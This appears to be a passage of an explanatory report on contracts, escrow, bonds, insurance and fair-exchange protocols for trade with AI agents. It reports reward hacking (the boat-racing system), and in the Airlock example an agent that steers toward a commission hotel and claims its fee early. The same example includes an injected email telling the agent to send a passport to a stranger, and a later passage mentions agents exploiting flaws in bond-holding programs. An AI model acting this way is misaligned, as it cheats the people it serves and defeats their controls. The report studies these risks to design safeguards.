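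A cheat may not need a new identity. Among agents with ratings on a 100-point scale, the typical agent needed one more top rating to reach an average of 90. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment the study looked for. An agent with a bad review can therefore raise its average for a few cents, and a newcomer can avoid paying dues by buying fake ratings.

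A bad reputation also does not reliably follow an agent from one blockchain to another. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores the same agent received on different blockchains.

One proposal is to link each rating to a payment or task that others can verify, and to limit the influence of each principal rather than each wallet. Verified payments alone would not be enough, because an operator can pay itself from a second wallet and then leave a false review backed by a genuine receipt. To limit influence by principal, the registry could group wallets that received their first funds from the same source. That would make it harder for an operator to start over with a new wallet, but the operator could still fund that wallet from a different source.

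## Thin contracts

A *thin contract* is an enforceable agreement on a few checkable terms that leaves the rest of the relationship open. It gives a buyer an enforceable claim against the person or firm that runs the seller, so a seller that changes its name loses its bad ratings but still owes its debts.

### A contract for the ten-part job

Suppose the job is to translate a 200-page manual into Spanish, so each of the ten parts has twenty pages. A thin contract would name the two principals and might then read:

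1. The seller translates the manual in ten parts and saves each part in the buyer's storage.
2. A part passes if all twenty pages are there, every number matches the original, and the technical terms follow the attached list. The buyer has one day to reject a part.
3. Each part is due three days after the buyer pays for it.
4. The price is 60 a part, in advance.
5. If a part is late or fails, and the seller doesn't correct it within a day, the seller returns the 60 and pays another 40. The buyer may then leave.
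6. A named arbitration service decides disputes from the files and the payment record.
7. If something happens that these terms don't cover, either side may leave once the current part has passed.

The extra 40 in the fifth term replaces the gain the buyer would have made on the part. It matters most at the last stage, where a dishonest seller would gain 40 by defaulting. If the seller only had to return the 60, defaulting would be profitable unless the buyer had at least a two-in-three chance of winning its claim and collecting the money. With the extra 40, a two-in-five chance is enough to deter default. A larger sum would deter more sellers, but courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum far above the likely loss.

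The buyer must also find the claim worth bringing. If a claim costs 50 in fees and time, suing for 100 makes sense only if the chance of collecting is above one half. A seller that knows the chance is 45% can default safely. Stages keep each loss small, so the buyer may not bother to pursue it. A thin contract therefore needs a forum where claims are cheap to bring.

### Why parties leave terms out

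The draft leaves out much, including whether the Spanish reads well, which model does the work, and what happens if the buyer revises the manual halfway through. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons economists and lawyers have found for these omissions. Even an agreement that looks complete usually has gaps. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

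Some gaps are oversights, as when nobody noticed that the manual has text inside its diagrams. The parties may leave out other terms because they would take too much effort to work out or would need expensive evidence in a dispute. "Reads naturally" is hard to put in a contract because an arbitrator could not easily verify it. The parties may also expect to know more later, and prefer to renegotiate then or let a third party fill the gap.

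A party may also keep quiet on purpose. A seller whose software handles diagrams badly will not propose a term about diagrams, because that would reveal the weakness.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with the reward functions that AI developers write, which score a system's actions during training. Like people who write contracts, developers can't foresee every situation and can reward only what they know how to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle among the targets that gave points and never finish the race.

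Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because courts and customs supply *implied terms*. Suppose a worker is paid by the box to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later stands in her way. She will walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she might lose money or her job, or feel bad about it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A present-day language model can often guess that the vase matters, but it doesn't earn wages that it could lose by breaking it.

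### What one more term costs

A buyer could respond to these gaps by writing a longer contract. Suppose the worst gap in the translation contract would cost the buyer 60 on average, the next 30, the next 15, and so on, and that each term costs 10 to write and enforce. Closing the three worst gaps costs 30 and leaves losses of 15, for a total of 45. Closing ten would cost about 100, nearly as much as the 120 the buyer would lose by closing none. If software cut the cost of each term to 2, the buyer should close five gaps.

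Extra terms also cause disputes, even when the seller is honest. Suppose each test wrongly fails a good part 2% of the time. Over the ten parts, an honest seller has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful failure with one test per part, and an 87% chance with ten. Much of the burden falls on the seller, who must correct work that was already good or argue about it.

### Work that passes the test and is still bad

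Tests also change what the seller does. Suppose the seller spends 15 of its 40 per part checking that the Spanish means the same as the original. None of the tests in the draft would detect a skipped check, but without the check a part is worth 50 to the buyer instead of 100. A seller that skips it earns 35 a part instead of 20.

If the buyer doesn't notice the skimping, it pays 600 for work worth 500, plus ten overheads of 5, and loses 150. It would have lost only 65 to a seller that took the first payment and disappeared. If the probability that the seller is honest is 0.55, the ten-stage deal is worth about 125 to the buyer when dishonest sellers skimp, compared with 163 when they disappear at once.

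Stronger rewards for measurable results can make this worse. Suppose a seller hopes for later orders and values the goodwill from careful work at 18 a part, so it does the meaning check even though skipping it would save 15. The buyer then offers a bonus of 5 for early delivery, which the seller can earn only by skipping the check. Skipping is now worth 20 to the seller, more than the goodwill, so it stops checking. The buyer ends up paying the extra 5 for a part that is worth 50 less.

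Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the examples of teachers, who may concentrate on test preparation if their pay depends on test scores, and mechanics, who may recommend unnecessary repairs if they are paid for each one they complete. In such cases it can be better to pay a flat fee and leave an easily measured result out of the contract.

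The buyer could instead pay for the outcome it wants, for example by making part of the price depend on how few Spanish-speaking customers call for help. That would reward clear writing, but the seller would also lose money if the product itself was confusing.

### Who is bound when agents agree

If two AI agents agree on the draft above and no human reads it, the buyer needs to know whether it has a contract and with whom. The most direct answer is in the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024 for countries to copy into their own law.

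Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The translation contract could therefore provide that any message signed with a certain key is attributed to the seller's principal. The operator could then replace the model behind the agent without changing who owes the refund.

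States that want a rule on unexpected actions can adopt an article that protects a principal from some of its agent's mistakes. The other side can't rely on an action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. If a fault made the seller's agent offer the whole job for 6 instead of 600, the buyer could hardly claim to have thought the offer was serious. But if the agent had merely bargained badly and accepted 500, the seller would probably be bound.

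The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. It is meant to supplement earlier UNCITRAL texts on electronic commerce, on which more than 100 jurisdictions have based laws, according to the UN Information Service (2024).

In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 upholds contracts made by "electronic agents" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets two such agents form a contract even if no individual knew of the terms. In the EU, the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow contracts by electronic means, but national contract law largely determines when an agent's action binds its user.

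Subcontracting makes it harder to know whom to sue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for delegating tasks to AI agents and people, proposes that liability follow the chain of contracts. If the seller hires a second agent that ruins a part, the buyer claims against the seller, and the seller claims against the second agent's principal. The buyer doesn't have to trace everyone involved, but the seller must be able to pay. Even with a contract, the buyer can't recover money from a principal who is insolvent or whom the buyer can't identify.

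### Contract rights for AI systems

Under all these rules, the debtor is a person or a firm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law give some AI systems rights of their own. They are concerned with future systems of human-level ability that carry out long-term plans for goals humans don't share, and they fear that the resulting conflict could become violent. According to their summary for LawAI, such systems could then make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for wrongs done to them, as corporations and states already can.

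The argument rests on human safety rather than AI welfare. According to the abstract posted by Goldstein (2024), these rights allow a long series of small, mutually beneficial trades, and the gains from trade far exceed those from war. As with repeated jobs, this works only if enough future trade is at stake. A system that earned 20 from each trade but could seize 400 by force would need to expect more than twenty further trades to prefer peace, even if it valued later gains as much as immediate ones.

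The main objection is that a legal duty doesn't motivate an agent that is indifferent to breaking it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, raise this point about legal obligations for AI agents in general. Property partly answers this, because an AI system that owned something it valued could lose it in court. But the court would have to be able to find and seize the property, which is least likely with the very powerful systems that Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

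In ordinary trade, such rights could even leave buyers worse off. If an AI seller had assets worth 50 and its operator was no longer liable, a buyer that had prepaid 600 could recover at most 50. The law could avoid this by keeping the operator liable as well.

### Contracts that a program enforces

Ciliberto and colleagues want to prevent breaches instead of compensating for them. In their system, the client and the contractor write the contract in a formal language. The contract contains clauses that must always hold, a goal that counts as completion, and conditions for ending the deal without completion, such as a deadline. The contractor's agent works inside an *Airlock*, an isolated program that holds the payment and controls every tool the agent can use. Before signing, both parties verify which software the Airlock is running.

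Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it must submit a mathematical proof that doing so will keep the clauses true. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Roughly, the statement is:

for every situation s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, and every situation s′ that the action could produce from s, the clauses hold in s′.

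The Airlock's description of the tool must also cover the action, since otherwise the list of possible results would be empty and the statement would be trivially true. The proof must allow for changes that may occur while the agent prepares it.

A small program checks each step of the proof. The action goes ahead only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message and can try something else. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is much easier, so the untrusted agent has to find it.

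Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The clauses limit spending to €2,000, allow the passport to go only to the consulate, and require a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel. An AI model that both sides chose in advance rates the hotels. The agency's €300 fee stays in the Airlock.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the proof fails. The model then rates it 5. Asking again doesn't help, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. The agent finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for €900, after which it can commit at most another €1,100. When someone emails it instructions to send the passport to a stranger, the Airlock blocks that too, without having to recognise the email as an attack.

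The agent also requests its fee too early, and the Airlock rejects the request because the visa is still pending. Once the rooms are booked and the visa is granted, the agent proves that the goal is met and the Airlock pays the €300. The family can't block the payment. If the consulate had refused the visa or thirty days had passed, the family would have got the €300 back. The agency therefore bears the risk of a refusal, even if it did everything right.

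For the translation job, a clause could limit the Airlock to releasing at most 60 for each part that has passed. A dishonest seller could then no longer take a payment and disappear, but it could still waste the buyer's time by doing nothing until the deadline.

### What a proof cannot cover

The proof shows only that the agent kept to the terms as written. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. Similarly, the seller that skips the meaning check would pass the tests in the translation contract, and the Airlock would pay it automatically. An arbitrator might find an implied duty to translate with reasonable care.

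The records may also be wrong. A payment that the Airlock recorded as within budget may later incur a fee, and a hotel may cancel a confirmed booking. The guarantee holds only if the descriptions of what each tool can do are accurate, the services honor their commitments, and the agent cannot act outside the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each of these assumptions.

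Judgments of quality are another weak point. A proof can establish that the chosen model rated a hotel 8, but not that the family will like it. A hotel could write its description to impress the model. A human expert could rate the hotel instead, but the rating would take longer and still be a matter of opinion.

An honest agent may also fail to find a proof in time and lose its fee. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved their guarantees and checked the proofs by computer, but they leave for later work how often agents would find the proofs they need and what resources the search would take. Until someone measures this, the system is most plausible for routine matters such as budgets and permitted recipients, where the proofs are short and parties can reuse standard terms.

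### Splitting work until someone can check it

Both courts and programs work better when the contract has a clear test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the agent should split the task further until available methods, such as automated tests or formal proofs, can verify each piece.

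In the translation job, a program can check the numbers and the technical terms. To check the meaning, the buyer could have a second translator read two randomly chosen pages of each part, at a cost of 4. If half the pages of a careless part contain serious errors, this check catches the problem 76% of the time. Against sellers that skimp on every part, it raises the deal's value to the buyer from 125 to about 159, even if the buyer never recovers any money.

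Splitting can produce pieces that pass separately but don't fit together, like the flight and the hotel. The ten parts of the manual form 45 pairs, and the two parts in any pair might use different names for the same button, so the buyer also needs a test of the whole manual.

A contract can also cost more than a simple task is worth once negotiation, drafting and verification are included, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Suppose a contract costs 20 and always recovers the buyer's money after a default. If the chance of default is 45%, the contract pays for itself only when more than about 44 is at risk. A single part at 60 would barely justify its own contract, which is a reason to write one contract for all ten parts.

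Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the party doing the work too, with compensation for cancellation and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. In the translation contract, a buyer who leaves when no part has failed might owe the seller 20, the seller's profit on one part. Each protection makes the contract less thin. They also want the contract to specify progress reports, access to data and how much freedom the agent has. These terms are reasonable for a hospital system but excessive for translating a manual.

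Some work is hard to split. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing an appealing logo, and say that such tasks usually need repeated feedback from a human. A buyer that doubts the seller can still divide the work by how easily it can check each piece. It could hire that seller for a first draft and have a translator it already trusts do the final reading.

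## Escrow, bonds and insurance

A contract gives the buyer a claim to its money, but the seller may have spent that money by the time the buyer wins the claim. Escrow, bonds and insurance set money aside before the work starts, so that the buyer has something to collect.

*Escrow* is money that a third party or a program holds until a stated condition is met, usually that the work has arrived and passed inspection. A *bond* is a deposit that its owner loses if a default is proven. An insurer charges a fee, the *premium*, and in return promises to pay for a loss from its own reserves.

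| | Whose money | Who holds it | What releases it | Who bears the risk meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The buyer's 600 | A third party or a program | Acceptance of the work; otherwise it returns to the buyer | The seller, for up to 400 of work |
| Bond | The seller's deposit | A third party or a program | Proof of default; otherwise it returns to the seller | The buyer, for any prepayment above the bond, and the seller, for a false finding of default |
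| Insurance | The insurer's reserves | The insurer | A valid claim | The insurer, and the buyer if the insurer refuses or cannot pay |

### Escrow

Suppose the buyer puts the whole 600 into escrow and the seller then does the job. If the release decision is reliable, the buyer pays only for work that passes, however dishonest the seller is. The seller spends 400 before it receives anything. Unlike a seller working on credit, it knows that the 600 exists, but it depends on someone to release the money.

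If the buyer alone decides, the seller needs at least a two-in-three chance that the buyer is honest, the same chance it would need when selling on credit. Requiring both parties to consent is only slightly better. A dishonest buyer that already has the translation can offer to release 300 if the seller gives up the rest, and a seller that has already spent 400 is better off accepting than getting nothing.

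An independent evaluator can make the decision instead, but its mistakes then matter. Let a be the chance that good work passes and b the chance that worthless work passes. Delivering earns the seller 600a − 400, and submitting rubbish earns it 600b. Even a dishonest seller will therefore deliver if

a − b > 400/600, or about 0.67.

An evaluator that passes 90% of good work and 20% of worthless work just meets this condition. An honest seller then earns 140 on average instead of 200, because it sometimes goes unpaid. If the evaluator passed 30% of worthless work, a dishonest seller would earn more by submitting worthless work, and the buyer would lose 180 on average despite the escrow.

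Dividing the job into ten stages reduces what the seller has at risk from 400 to 40. The parties can also put the work itself into escrow. If the buyer can inspect a few pages but receives the rest only when the seller is paid, a dishonest buyer cannot keep both the work and the money. The seller could still lose the cost of its work if the buyer walked away.

Escrow protects only the price. A seller that misused the buyer's customer list could do 200 of damage and lose only its fee. The seller has to put up its own money to cover that damage.

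### How large a bond must be

Let G be the seller's extra gain from default, meaning what it gets by defaulting minus what it gets by performing. Let q be the chance that the buyer can prove the default. A bond of B costs a defaulting seller qB on average, so it deters default if

B > G/q.

If the buyer prepays in full, the seller gets 600 by defaulting and 200 by performing, so G is 400. If q is 0.8, the bond must exceed 500. If the buyer instead prepays for ten parts one at a time, the seller gets 60 by defaulting on a part and 20 by delivering it, so G is 40 and the bond only has to exceed 50. The same bond can cover all ten parts because the buyer stops after the first default.

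An arrangement can deter default without fully compensating for it. If the buyer paid in full upfront and the seller defaulted anyway, perhaps because it could not do the job, a bond of 500 would leave the buyer 200 short on average.

Honest sellers can also lose their bonds through a false finding of default. If this happens with probability f, a seller who performs still has an expected loss of fB, so the condition becomes (q − f)B > G.

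*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) measured both chances for AI agents. Despite its name, the system is a bond, because the payout comes from a deposit by the agent's own provider. The provider registers promises that a program can check, such as a promise that the agent will email only people on a list. The system records each action the agent takes with a tool and stores a fingerprint of the record on a blockchain, so that later changes can be detected. When a user files a claim, the provider must send the record to a verifier within three days, or the user wins.

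Across three benchmarks, the check found a breach in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one, and wrongly reported one in 6.7% of the clean runs. When the researchers modified some agents to log permissions in a fixed format, the rates rose to 79.8% and 7.4%. With the original logs, the check did worst in simulated customer service, where it caught only 16% to 19% of the runs with a breach because customers had given permission in ordinary conversation.

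The table shows the bond that each pair of rates would require for the ten-part job.

| Evidence of default | Default proven | False alarms | Bond with full prepayment | Bond with ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80% | none | 500 | 50 |
| All benchmarks, original logs | 63.6% | 6.7% | 703 | 70 |
| All benchmarks, better logs | 79.8% | 7.4% | 552 | 55 |
| Customer service, one model, original logs | 16.3% | none in 41 runs | 2,460 | 246 |

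These bonds are probably too small for a seller that cheats deliberately. Most breaches in the benchmarks came from an agent's own mistakes or from outside attackers, whereas a seller that planned to default would try to leave no record. The rates also hold only if the buyer notices every breach.

The buyer may also cheat by claiming a default that never happened. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore make claimants post a deposit, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. If a false claim had a 7.4% chance of winning 500, a deposit of about 40 would make it unprofitable. A buyer could still profit if it could predict which honest runs the program would misjudge.

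A provider that knows a reliable way to make its agent break a promise can also drain its own reserve. It can trigger the breach in a session of its own and claim the payout before real users file claims. Everyone would see the empty reserve, so the provider could do this only once under that name.

### Who can afford a bond

A bond of 500 is more than the job costs to do. It would exclude an honest seller with savings of 100 but not a dishonest seller with enough money. If half of the honest sellers and none of the dishonest ones dropped out for this reason, the honest share would fall from 0.55 to about 0.38. The bond would still deter the remaining sellers from defaulting if the estimate of 0.8 for q was right, but if q was actually 0.5, the buyer would face more sellers ready to default.

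Staging makes the bond affordable, since 50 is less than the payment for one part. A seller with no savings could leave its profit of 20 from each of the first three parts in escrow, which would put 60 at stake by the end of the third. The buyer would have less protection during those parts.

The small bond works only if the seller takes one job at a time. A seller that took ten such jobs at once and defaulted on all of them would gain an extra 400 and forfeit a single deposit of 50. A bond must therefore grow with the total value of the jobs its owner could default on before anyone reacts. An AI agent can take on many jobs in a few seconds, so this total can rise quickly.

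The seller cannot solve the problem by paying the bond out of the buyer's prepayment. If it received 600 and deposited 500, the deposit would in effect be escrow, and the seller would have only 100 to spend on work costing 400.

### What insurance adds

If an insurer covers the buyer's prepayment and knows no more about the seller than the buyer does, its expected payout is 0.45 × 600 = 270, which is the fair premium before its own costs and profit. The insured buyer gains 400 if the seller is honest and loses nothing if it isn't, which is worth 220 on average. After the premium, the deal is worth −50 on average, the same as without insurance, so fair insurance reduces the buyer's risk but leaves its expected loss unchanged.

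Insurance helps more if the insurer knows the seller better than the buyer does. Suppose an insurer has inspected the seller's records and offers the same cover for 120. The deal is then worth 100 to the buyer at the buyer's best estimate of the chance that the seller is honest, and 40 even if that chance is only 0.4. The low quote is also evidence that the seller is honest, provided the insurer has the reserves to pay a claim.

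Without such knowledge, a single premium drives away the buyers with the safest deals. A buyer that puts the chance of honesty at 0.7 expects to lose 180 and will not pay 270 for cover. As these buyers leave, the remaining deals are riskier on average and the premium has to rise. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. A fully insured buyer gains nothing from a background check on the seller. An insured seller may be a bigger problem, since default costs it only the *deductible*, the part of the loss it pays itself. Insurers can respond by raising the deductible or requiring precautions. According to Fortune (2025), the startup AIUC bases its approach to insuring AI agents on a standard with auditable safeguards.

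AI agents also create an unusual problem for an insurer's reserves, because copies of one model can share a hidden flaw and may all default together. Suppose an insurer covers 100 prepayments of 600 and each seller has a 5% chance of defaulting, so the fair premium is 30 per prepayment. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than eleven is below 1%, and reserves of 6,600 will nearly always be enough. If the sellers all default together, the insurer would owe 60,000 one time in twenty, although its average loss is still 3,000.

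GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses could be correlated because a few companies supply most of the underlying models. It also says that insurers already carry much of this risk, unpriced, under policies written for other purposes. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* reports that AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies, while specialised cover remains scarce. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody has clearly assigned or priced the losses agents cause. GovAI expects that cover with limits in the billions could exist by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

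### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines escrow, a bond and insurance in the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for when money may move during a job. Every job goes through request, negotiation, transaction, evaluation and closure, unless it is cancelled early.

In one example, a user called Andy has his assistant hire another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The two agents negotiate a fee of $2 and sign the agreement. The fee doesn't have to be paid until the job is finished, so it goes into escrow. The hired agent then submits evidence of the exchange, and an evaluator decides whether the fee is released or refunded.

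The $10 cannot wait, because the agent needs it to make the exchange. It therefore passes through its own states:

1. Awaiting a request: the agent asks an *underwriter*, the insurer in this system, to cover the $10.
2. Under review: the underwriter approves, for a premium of $0.20 and a $1 bond from the agent.
3. Premium pending: Andy pays the $0.20.
4. Collateral requested: the agent posts the $1.
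5. Approval pending: the assistant signs, and so does either Andy or the underwriter.
6. Releasable: the system sends the $10 to the agent.
7. Execution pending: the agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.

An evaluator then checks the result. If the agent has failed in a way the policy covers, it may forfeit its $1, and Andy can claim his loss up to the policy limit. If the underwriter refuses cover or the agent refuses to post the bond, Andy can accept the whole risk himself, or the job ends.

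The $1 bond would hardly deter an agent that could keep the $10. The underwriter would lose up to $9 each time, so a $0.20 premium covers its average loss only if this happens in fewer than about one job in 45. The translation job would need only the escrowed fee, since the seller doesn't handle any of the buyer's other money.

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the agent had to receive money before anyone could check the result. Agents failed 15% of the time on average. Users bought cover if it looked cheaper than their expected loss. The larger the bond, the more often agents refused to post it, and half of the users whose agent refused went ahead without cover.

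When an accurate underwriter charged only its expected loss, users bought cover in 44.6% of cases and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. A 10% surcharge left it 3,419 ahead. When it charged double, only 12.6% bought cover and losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that missed every risk looked very successful by the users' measure, with 82% buying cover, but it ended 67,483 in debt.

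The fall in losses overstates the benefit to users, because the simulation doesn't count the premiums they paid. The simulation also can't show whether bonds deter dishonesty, since each agent's chance of failure stays the same whatever it has at stake. Failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the surcharge, but only because some jobs never went ahead. The simulation also treats failures as independent, so it leaves out cases where many copies of one model fail together. The researchers did not fit the numbers to real markets.

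### Bonds for accidental damage

An agent can act within its permissions and still do damage far beyond its fee. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Recourse, a system that pays for losses they call compensable, such as those from deleting too much of a database. The operator deposits a bond and registers a contract that names the permitted action, the repair method and the compensation formula. After a failure, the system tries the repair first, and the bond then pays for any remaining loss, up to a cap.

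In a simulated database with injected faults, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (± 12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that only checked permissions and attempted repairs. An ordinary escrow run by one company, with the same payout rule, achieved the same reduction, so Recourse's blockchain made no difference to uncompensated harm. The blockchain's purpose is to stop the operator from keeping the money after losing a claim.

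Much of the improvement came from refusing actions rather than compensating for harm. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of that reduction, and the other 1,332 came from actions that the system refused to carry out. Some of the refused actions might have been useful.

In the simulations, a bond ten times the maximum payout covered up to eight simultaneous failures but left 2,983 units unpaid when sixteen occurred. When nobody challenged inflated claims, losses rose to about five times their normal level.

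Small claims may not be worth filing on a blockchain. By the paper's figures, settling an undisputed claim costs about 6 cents at the network fee measured in testing but $278 at the highest fee considered, which is more than a quarter of a $1,000 payout.

### Insurers that post the bond

A seller without savings could pay somebody else to post its bond. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes a market of insurers that do this for AI agents. The insurer deposits enough to cover the user's loss. In return, the agent pays a premium and lets the insurer read its private logs. Specialist insurers could each check one aspect of the agent, such as its resistance to manipulation or its spending limits, and a main insurer could rely on their certificates.

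The agent still needs a reason not to default, because the money at stake is the insurer's. Hu and Chen require the agent's deposit plus the value of its future business to exceed its gain from misbehaving. In the prepaid job, a seller with 100 to deposit would need to expect more than 300 in future profit, or about two more jobs. This works only if other insurers would recognise the seller after a default and refuse to insure it.

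Insuring the whole prepayment may also cost too much, but staging makes insurance cheaper, as it does bonds. An insurer that expected 45% of sellers to default would charge 270, while an honest seller earns only 200 from the job. With ten stages, if dishonest sellers defaulted at the first, the insurer would pay out 27 on average, and an honest seller could afford a premium to cover that.

Hu and Chen offer a proof but no simulation, and they assume that a verifier never makes a mistake. Their rule for when a user will take a denied claim to the verifier also seems too loose. It requires twice the loss plus the dispute bond to exceed the verifier's fee, but appears to leave out the loss the user has already suffered. With a loss of 60, a dispute bond of 10 and a fee of 100, the rule is satisfied, but a user who had to pay the fee would spend 100 to gain 70. Charging the fee to whoever loses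 the dispute, as they suggest elsewhere, would solve this.

### Hostages

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied how parties can support a deal when they have no court and no third party they both trust to hold a deposit. One side can give the other a *hostage*, something of value that it loses if it breaks its word. Two firms can also become hostages to each other. In Williamson's example, oil companies supplied one another in different regions, so each could retaliate if the other stopped delivering.

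A buyer holding a hostage doesn't have to prove a default to anyone, but it might keep the hostage even if the seller performs. The best hostage is therefore worth a lot to its owner and little to the holder. If the seller hands over something worth 450 to itself and nothing to the buyer, the buyer gains nothing by keeping it, and the seller would lose more by forfeiting it than the 400 it could gain by defaulting.

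The buyer could still demand a ransom. The same bargaining makes losing the hostage less of a threat after a default, because the seller could keep the 600 and buy the hostage back. If they split the difference, the seller would pay 225 and still be 175 better off than if it had done the work. On those terms, the hostage would have to be worth more than 800 to the seller to deter a default.

Software makes a poor hostage because its owner can keep a copy. A secret can work as a hostage because the holder can threaten to publish it. But the holder can't convincingly give it back, since the holder could keep a copy and make the same threat after the job is done.

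### Deposits that a party can outgrow or seize

All of these deposits assume that the party that posted them will still want them back and can't simply take them. Both assumptions may fail in the case Patell and Guest (2026) consider in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One idea is for the United States to place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks that promise. Spending money it could never recover would not work as well, because an aggressive state would spend the money too and then threaten its rivals anyway.

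Patell and Guest see three difficulties. The first is that if the assets are returned on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then to break the agreement. The seller in the ten-part job could likewise wait to cheat if it got its deposit of 50 back before the last part. Patell and Guest propose a deposit that its owner can use without taking it back, such as AI chips in another country that the United States operates remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips after a breach.

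The right amount is also hard to set, because a state with powerful AI might gain so much that a deposit that seems huge today would look trivial. Similarly, a bond of 500 deters a seller that could gain 400 by cheating, but no longer does if the seller later finds a way to gain 4,000. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time or using things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

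Finally, a powerful state might take its deposit back by force. If the seller in the example had an even chance of recovering a forfeited bond, the bond would have to exceed 1,000 instead of 500. If the holder can destroy the assets as soon as it sees a breach, the state has to attack its rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. An AI agent that found a flaw in the program holding its bond would pose a similar threat, but destroying that bond would leave the buyer with no compensation.

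## Mediators, evaluators and arbitrators

Escrow and bonds need somebody to decide when the money moves, and neither side can safely leave that decision to the other. A third party can make it, but third parties cost money and may themselves be untrustworthy. Computer scientists have shown that no procedure without a third party is perfect.

### Fair exchange

In a *fair exchange*, either each side receives what the other promised or neither receives anything. Suppose the seller has finished the translation, the buyer has the 600, and they want to swap over the internet. Whoever sends first may get nothing back. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties without a trusted third party. They showed that such a procedure would also solve the consensus problem, in which computers must agree on a value even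 though messages may arrive late and one computer may stop. Earlier work had proved that no deterministic procedure always solves that problem.

A simpler argument conveys the idea. Messages travel one at a time. At the start neither side can obtain the other's item, and at the end both can, so one message must be the first to give a side everything it needs. Sending that message gains the sender nothing, so once it arrives, the receiver can obtain the sender's item but the sender can't obtain the receiver's, and a dishonest receiver will stop there.

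This rules out a perfect guarantee, but the risk can still be small. With stages of 60, or the shrinking pieces Martin and Schlag proposed, someone is exposed at every step, but only to a small loss. Software does not remove the need for a third party either. The Airlock Ciliberto and colleagues designed is a third party in the form of a program, and a blockchain is one made up of many computers.

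The third party doesn't have to take part in every deal. In *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (1997), N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner described a procedure that uses it only when something goes wrong. Applied to the translation, it would run roughly like this:

1. The seller signs a promise that describes the file, and the buyer signs a promise to pay 600 for it.
2. The seller sends the file.
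3. The buyer sends the 600.
4. If something fails to arrive, the side that is missing it takes the signed promises to the third party, which completes the exchange or cancels it.

If both parties are honest, they never pay the third party or wait for it. A dishonest party gains nothing by stopping halfway, because the third party will then finish the exchange without that party's cooperation.

To do that, the third party must be able to supply the missing item or take back the one already sent. Nobody can take back a translation the buyer has read, so if the file goes first, the third party needs a way to collect the 600, such as a signed payment order on an account the buyer can't empty in the meantime.

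### Three moments to step in

Third parties differ mainly in when they act. A *mediator* carries out the exchange for those who delegate to it, following a rule it announced in advance. An *evaluator* judges the work after delivery and before payment. An *arbitrator* acts only if the parties are in dispute, like the third party in the optimistic protocol. One organisation may do all three jobs, but each requires different knowledge. A mediator only has to know who has delegated, whereas an evaluator must tell good work from bad, and an arbitrator must also work out what the parties agreed.

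### A mediator that protects those who use it

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*, studied mediators that cannot force anyone to use them or punish anyone who doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a mediator can still make cooperation safe. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but if only one does, it defects on that player's behalf.

The ten-part job becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the buyer decides whether to pay 600 and the seller decides whether to do the job, with neither knowing the other's choice. Each is better off withholding payment or work, whatever the other does. Suppose either can now hand its decision to the mediator. The table gives the buyer's gain, then the seller's.

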